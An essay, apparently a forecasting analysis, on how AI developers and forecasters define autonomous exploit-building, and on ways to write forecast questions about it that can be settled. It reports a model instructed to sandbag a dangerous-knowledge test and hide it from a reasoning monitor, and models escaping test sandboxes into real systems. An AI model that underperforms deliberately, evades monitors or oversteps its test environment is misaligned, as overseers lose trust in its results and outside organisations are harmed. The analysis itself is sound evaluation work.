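- **"Many".** OpenAI mentions "several" of these supervised evaluations but gives results for only two targets. It has other evidence of breadth. Irregular reported zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, and Astra beat 10 of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test in which all but one of the flaws were zero-days. GPT-5.6 Sol beat one. But the Sandbox Bench targets are individual components similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems, and the company says its security doesn't depend on them.

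The evidence that Astra can work without expert guidance is strong, at least for the two products. The evidence for "many hardened" systems is weaker, because it depends on how much the other results count. OpenAI doesn't report a success against a military or industrial system, or say whether Astra also meets the attack condition, but it didn't need to because either condition is enough.

### How Google DeepMind judges uplift

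Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much a model would help attackers, whether or not it can work alone. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company described its cyber work as studying how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks.

The company used to test for autonomy separately. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests for both "Cyber Autonomy Level 1" and "Cyber Uplift Level 1". The April 2026 framework has only the uplift level.

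People directed the work on XBOW's Chrome chain, so it is weak evidence that the model meets OpenAI's exploit condition. But XBOW estimates that the model saved months of expert work, which is good evidence of uplift even allowing for the company's earlier preparation. That alone wouldn't meet Google's threshold, because a single browser chain doesn't establish that the model adds harm at a severe scale.

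Conversely, an exploit that a model built alone might provide little uplift if it cost more than hiring an expert to write it.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it before a model reaches the full level. According to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but did not provide the uplift required for the full level. This judgement depended on whether the uplift was "sufficient", which the framework does not quantify.

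A model that reaches the alert threshold isn't necessarily close to the full level. Google DeepMind investigates. If it decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the full level, it may change the alert threshold. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, considers it an improvement overall but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

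### Broad and exact wording

The best argument for broad wording is that tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI retired two tests for High capability because newer models had saturated them. ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, and Astra had a perfect score by September. If OpenAI had defined Critical in 2025 as a score on an existing test, it would probably have had to replace the definition by now. Instead, it could apply the same two conditions to new evidence.

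An exact threshold is also easier to game. A developer could train a model on similar tasks until it passed, or stop just short of the score that would trigger stricter rules. The model could also distort the result. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it underperforms by choice. But deliberate underperformance would be a serious problem if a low score automatically cleared a model. OpenAI bases its decisions on "holistic judgment", so it can discount a score it doesn't trust.

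Broad wording also lets a company act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did in August. A company would have little reason to wait for an exact number of successful attacks if the first few already showed that the model was dangerous.

The main argument against broad wording is that two careful readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. One could conclude that Astra is Critical because it broke into a current browser and an operating system without expert guidance, and found zero-days in several other kinds of product. Another could accept those findings but object that two fully described successes aren't "many", or that Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets. Further testing might narrow the disagreement, but it couldn't settle how many successes count as "many".

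OpenAI also interprets its own definitions. An internal group of its leaders recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A Critical designation can delay a profitable product, which gives the company a reason to decide that a model falls just short, and vague wording gives it room to do so. OpenAI did designate Astra as Critical, which suggests that it won't always avoid the designation.

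The wording of the cyber category matters most because it is the only category where, at the High level, OpenAI lists safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber".

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI still used the 2025 conditions to judge Astra in September.

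For a safety decision, I would keep the broad threshold and add published examples of evidence that would be enough to meet it.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI gives "indicative thresholds" for its biology tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level, but it gives none for its cyber tests. A cyber threshold might require working exploits against the current stable releases of five products from a published list, with default settings and no human messages after the first. OpenAI could still designate a model that fell short as having reached the level if other evidence showed it was dangerous, and outsiders would know in advance roughly what OpenAI meant by "many" and "hardened".

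## Why forecasters reach opposite answers from the same results

Forecasters seldom publish examples of what would prove them right, so two of them can read the same news and draw opposite conclusions. In October 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents could already "hack autonomously". That December, Axios reported in *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* that fully autonomous AI cyberattacks "remain out of reach", partly because attacks still required specialised tooling.

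Axios used the word more loosely elsewhere in the same article, writing that an agent called Artemis had "autonomously" found flaws in a Stanford University network and beaten nine of the ten human researchers who took part. An agent that works alone once people have built its tools could meet the standard of Adkins and colleagues but not Axios's stricter one.

### What public forecasts leave out

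In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period "to 2027". It expects skilled attackers to remain involved. The assessment defines none of these terms, and it's unclear whether the period includes 2027.

GPT-6 Astra has since taken over the simulated network Zero Energy without human help. If a laboratory attack counts and that network was hard enough, the event NCSC thought unlikely has already happened. But NCSC was assessing threats from criminals and states, so it may have meant only attacks on real victims. NCSC also thought it highly likely that AI would make skilled attackers who can adapt or build their own models better at finding and exploiting zero-days. So its doubts about full automation don't mean it thought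 AI was bad at writing exploits.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, measures AI by its "hacking horizon". A model has a horizon of five hours if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people five hours, at no greater cost than the team. Dean expected the best internal model at the leading American company to have a horizon of 5 hours in December 2026, 24 hours in April 2027 and 400 hours in August 2027.

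Dean based the early figures on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The fastest human team took 25 hours to solve the hardest one. Dean assumed that a team facing a real task would have to try about five approaches before one worked, so a perfect Cybench score corresponds to a horizon of only five hours.

XBOW estimated that a Chrome chain took 500 to 760 working days in total before language models, or about 800 to 1,200 hours if a team of five shared the work. On Dean's figures, AI wouldn't solve half of the tasks that long until after August 2027, yet XBOW, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported browser chains in 2026. Anyone who took the forecast to mean that no such chain would appear before late 2027 was wrong, but the chains don't refute the forecast itself, because a few successes don't establish a 50% success rate and XBOW's researchers directed the work. Dean's definition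 also doesn't specify an end point, which defences are on or how reliable the exploit has to be.

Dean also reports a January 2025 poll in which about ten people at a security forecasting session estimated how long a horizon an AI system would need before it could find exploits in its own server and take root control. The server was in a data centre able to withstand the standard operations of leading state hackers. Their answer came to 271 days. The poll question was unusually clear about the starting position, the end point and the strength of the target, but it didn't specify how often the attack had to succeed.

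A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, has a much lower threshold: a report by the end of 2032 that an AI broke into someone else's computer on its own. On its face, guessing a password would be enough. In a copy of the question on another site, Manifold, traders put the chance at 88%.

The word "independently" in the question is hard to interpret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had reported that its models had used a zero-day to leave a test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies were running cybersecurity tests, so a strict reader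 could say that people had started the models hacking. But the question's background text emphasises actions that a system's creators might not have predicted, and these incidents seem to fit.

The vaguest forecast comes from a security researcher, Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Heelan describes giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a small JavaScript engine, QuickJS, with address randomisation, a sandbox and several other defences on. The model had to write chosen text to a chosen file, and it succeeded. That is good evidence that a model can get past many defences in a small program. It is less clear what would make the forecast true, because "industrialisation" could mean that machines write most exploits, or only that anyone with enough money can order one.

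### The same results under four definitions

A single benchmark can give opposite impressions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a test of "end-to-end exploit development", but even a perfect score leaves the attacker inside the browser's process sandbox. Brumley, who helped create ExploitBench, emphasises what is missing. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Exploit Chrome V8 with High Success Rate* (2026) reports Brumley's figure of 73% success against V8, but adds that the leading models did not escape the sandbox. ThreatCluster listed the story on 2 August, the day XBOW began building its Chrome chain.

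The following definitions of an "autonomous full-chain exploit" run from loose to strict, and each adds conditions to the one before:

- Component: AI wrote most of an exploit that runs the attacker's code in some part of a real product.
- Full chain: the exploit also starts from a remote attacker's real position and runs code on the victim's machine, outside every sandbox.
- Self-directed: the model also found the flaws and planned the attack without expert guidance, and the target was a current release.
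- Strict: nobody sent the agent anything after the start, and the finished exploit works in at least nine launches out of ten.

| Result | Component | Full chain | Self-directed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hacktron's Discord chain | Yes | No, the attacker must already control a script on the site | No | No |
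| Calif's Chrome chain | Yes | No, it stops in the graphics process | No | No |
| XBOW's Chrome chain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit | Yes | Yes, with one flaw | Yes | Unknown reliability |
| Astra's browser chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, experts changed the target partway through |
| Anthropic's October Chrome chain | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unknown |

A forecaster using any of the first three definitions can correctly say that AI has already achieved autonomous full-chain exploitation, while one using the strict definition can correctly say that no published result shows it. The lack of a published result doesn't prove that it has never happened, because Anthropic may already have a chain that meets every condition but not have published the details.

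Calif's chain is the only one in the table with a published reliability figure near 100%, but it fails other conditions. A forecaster who requires a single chain to meet every condition is therefore waiting for both better models and better records.

### Two tests for a disagreement

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell whether people disagree about the world or only about words. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. People can therefore agree about every movement and still disagree about whether the man went round the squirrel.

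In Chalmers's test, the method of elimination, the two sides stop using the contested word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if settling it would lead reasonable people to settle the original question too. If the two sides find such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If they can't, it is probably verbal, except in rare cases where the contested word is so basic that nothing can replace it.

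The test works well on two descriptions of XBOW's Chrome chain. The Hacker News called it "AI-assisted". Antipov (2026) gave the AI nearly all the credit in the headline *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows* ("XBOW's AI independently assembled a Chrome and Windows exploit chain").

If both writers accept XBOW's account, in which researchers decided which parts to join, and stop using "AI-assisted", "independently" and any synonyms, they have little left to argue about except the word "assembled". That word could mean two things. The headline contradicts XBOW's account if Antipov meant that the AI chose which parts to combine, but it could be true if it means only that agents wrote the code that joined them.

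One factual question might remain, which is whether the agents would have built a chain if the researchers had said nothing. People who accept all of XBOW's account can still disagree about this, and agreeing on it might lead them to agree about independence too, so their dispute is only partly verbal. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing, so the same two headlines could lead to a factual dispute between one pair of readers and a verbal one between another.

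Chalmers also suggests replacing a contested word with numbered versions. Autonomous₁ could mean that agents did most of the technical work, and autonomous₂ that no person influenced the work after it started. XBOW's chain appears to be autonomous₁ but was certainly not autonomous₂. Readers who accept both statements may have no disagreement left about whether the chain was autonomous.

The clairvoyant test, from decision analysis, checks the wording of a forecast question. A question passes if someone who knows every fact about the past and future, but won't make judgements on anyone's behalf, could answer it at once.

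A clairvoyant who could recite every message the researchers sent still couldn't answer "Did XBOW's AI build the chain independently?" without asking how much redirection is compatible with independence. "AI-assisted" is also too vague, because almost any use of AI could count as assistance. But the clairvoyant could immediately answer "Did a researcher tell an agent to stop one search and start another between 2 and 7 August?"

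A question about what would have happened without the researchers needs more care because those events never happened. It can be settled if it asks for the result of a removal test that XBOW actually runs, such as whether at least ten of 20 repeats without the researchers produce a chain.

Verbal disputes can still matter. Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples, and a safety framework is similar, because a company may have to stop work on a model if it decides that "Critical" applies. People have good reason to argue over the word there, but in a forecast they usually do better to replace it.

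### How the same beliefs can give 90% and 15%

Suppose someone asks Rosa and Karim whether AI will autonomously build a full exploit chain against Alder, the invented browser, by the end of next year. Rosa says 90% and Karim says 15%, though both would accept every number in this table.

| What happens by the end of next year | Chance, if everything above it happens | Chance of everything so far |
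|---|---|---|
| AI agents do most of the work on a full chain against some version of Alder | 90% | 90% |
| At least one such chain works on the latest stable release with default settings | 2 in 3 | 60% |
| At least one of those chains involves no human input after the start | 1 in 2 | 30% |
| At least one of those works in nine launches out of ten | 1 in 2 | 15% |

Rosa answered the question in the first row, while Karim answered one that requires all four rows. Karim's figure is 0.90 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 15%. Rosa would also say 15% if she answered Karim's question.

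News will widen the apparent gap. Suppose a company publishes an exploit chain against the latest stable release, which the agents built with help from its researchers. The events in the first two rows have then happened. If the news doesn't change their views on the remaining rows, Rosa moves to 100% and Karim to 25%. Rosa may think Karim is ignoring the evidence, although they have both updated on it in the same way.

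A survey that averaged their original answers would report 52.5%, a probability that neither of them assigns to either event. Apparent agreement can be just as misleading. If a third forecaster, Lena, answers 90% but has Karim's strict question in mind, she seems to agree with Rosa, but she gives the strict event six times the probability that Rosa does.

### Whether laboratory results carry over

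Some disagreements survive even when everyone uses the same definitions. One is how much a laboratory result reveals about attacks on live targets.

Much of what a test shows about an exploit against an ordinary program also applies to real attacks, because a standard copy of Chrome on a test machine is the same software that people run at home. A real attacker would still have to get the victim to open the malicious page, and might face a different version of the program or a security team that notices the attack. Those obstacles matter more in an attack on a company, where the intruder has to stay hidden while moving between machines.

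The July incidents show that models can get into real organisations' systems as well as simulated ones. They are weaker evidence about well-defended targets, because a model that ends up on the internet may come across a poorly protected system. OpenAI's case is the more worrying of the two on this point, because its models had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to leave the test environment.

Tests can also make AI look less dangerous than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that an AI system may fail a test at a step that a person could easily handle. A real attacker would do that step by hand and carry on. Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. Outside groups have reportedly used better scaffolds to reveal skills that pre-release tests missed.

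Forecasters also can't easily check the answer against real attacks. According to the same report, people can rarely use incident reports to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. InternetUA's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* (2026) found no evidence that attackers had used Anthropic's October exploits outside the laboratory. That would be expected, since Anthropic had reported the flaws to the software makers, and it is weak evidence of what attackers with a similar model would do.

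AI capabilities can also grow without a matching increase in harm. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters about attacks that disrupt critical infrastructure in G20 countries, excluding attempts that defenders blocked and most disruptions of under two hours. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no qualifying attack happened. The forecast covered the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview was writing exploits that no earlier model could. Someone could therefore have been right to expect both rapid progress and no such attack.

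GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities would lead to harm. It models one kind of attack, worms that destroy data as they spread, similar to WannaCry and NotPetya. Two forecasters who disagree about live targets could use a model like this to find the specific step they disagree on. For instance, they might agree that AI can write the exploit but disagree about how often defenders would stop the worm from spreading.

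### Whether the remaining human part is essential

Forecasters also disagree about whether the agent could succeed without human help. If the help is essential, the agent will keep failing without it, however many runs it gets. Otherwise, the agent will still succeed, perhaps after more time and money.

In Hacktron's Discord project, a person did about 20 hours of hands-on work over a week, and the model cost around $2,283, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. VPNCentral concluded that AI wasn't ready to replace exploit developers but might let experts work faster. Hacktron later tested three models from a newer generation, and its *Security research & insights* reports, under a headline reading "Exploit Development as We Know It Is Dead", that only GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a complete chain. Both conclusions could be right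 for the models they describe, but one completed chain isn't enough to justify the headline.

Calif says that three people built its Chrome chain part-time, and that the one who found all the flaws had virtually no background in browser research. Finding them therefore didn't require deep knowledge of browsers, though it might have required general security experience. Someone also had to decide that the first working version wasn't reliable enough.

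OpenAI's supervised tests come closer to showing whether expert guidance is necessary, because its experts weren't allowed to contribute ideas. Astra's success suggests that expert guidance was convenient but not necessary for those two products. The same may not be true of every product, or of XBOW's older model.

The number of skilled people limits how many chains attackers can build if human guidance is essential, but money is the main limit if guidance is only convenient. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* considers the further possibility of agents that run whole campaigns at the level of today's top criminal groups without "meaningful" human direction. Forecasters could not use this definition to settle a bet without a rule for which directions are meaningful.

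### A question that passes the test

A forecaster could avoid most of these problems by asking the following question.

Will an AI agent build an exploit chain for Chrome that meets all of these conditions, in a run that starts during 2027?

1. The chain works on the newest stable release of Chrome for Windows on the day the run starts. Chrome has its default settings, and Windows 11 has every update available that day.
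2. The user opens one web page and does nothing else. The chain then starts a program that the testers named before the run, with at least the ordinary rights of the logged-in user.
3. When the run starts, nobody has publicly described any flaw that the chain uses, and Chromium's public source code doesn't contain a fix for any of them.
4. The testers may supply source code, tools and written instructions, but the instructions name no vulnerability and no part of Chrome except its sandbox. After the run starts, no person sends the agent anything or changes its files until it delivers the chain. Software may approve commands and send messages that the testers wrote beforehand.
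5. The testers start no more than ten runs with the same model, tools and instructions.
6. The delivered chain, without changes, works in at least 27 of its first 30 launches, each on a freshly started machine.
7. By 31 March 2028, Google or the AI Security Institute publicly confirms that it has checked all six conditions above. Otherwise, the answer is no.

The clairvoyant could answer this question without deciding what "autonomous", "hardened" or "reliable" means. Condition 6 requires a count, so nobody has to estimate the chain's true success rate. Under condition 7, a secret success counts as a no, so a forecaster has to consider both whether a company's model could succeed and whether the company would let outsiders check its work.

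### Whether exact questions miss what matters

The answer to the drafted question could be no even in cases that would reassure few people who worry about AI-built exploits. It would be no if a model repeated Anthropic's October Chrome chain in 2027 with no help, because that chain ran on a Mac. It would also be no if an agent broke into Safari, or if a tester sent a single message saying "thanks".

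A looser question can come closer to the real concern. One on Manifold, *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*, asks whether AI can "meaningfully improve" the ability of non-experts to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or cause other severe harm. The creator says that acting as a somewhat better search engine isn't enough. That helps, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask how large an improvement is meaningful. The question also combines cyberattacks with biological and nuclear weapons, so a yes wouldn't show which danger had arrived.

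One remedy is to ask several precise questions about the same concern. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* recommends this for businesses, because their broad questions about the future rarely have a single measurable answer. A question about exploit chains could have one version that covers any major browser, another that permits human guidance and a third without the reliability condition. A separate question could cover harm to real victims.

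Such a cluster also shows where forecasters disagree. Rosa and Karim would have discovered their misunderstanding at once if each had given four numbers instead of one. If two forecasters gave similar answers whenever human guidance was allowed and very different answers when it wasn't, they would be disagreeing about whether the guidance is essential.

A forecaster can also leave the judgement to a panel. Many questions in *Long list of AI questions* refer to a "resolution council", a group that would reach a subjective verdict when facts alone can't settle the matter. The clairvoyant could answer such a question, because it is about what the panel will decide. But forecasters then have to predict how the panel will judge as well as how AI will progress, so the panel should publish its verdicts on existing results, such as XBOW's chain, before anyone makes a forecast.

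The panel's question and the exact questions can be asked at the same time. If the panel answers yes but the answer to every exact question is no, the exact questions have left out something important, and the panel's reasons should show which condition to change in the next round.
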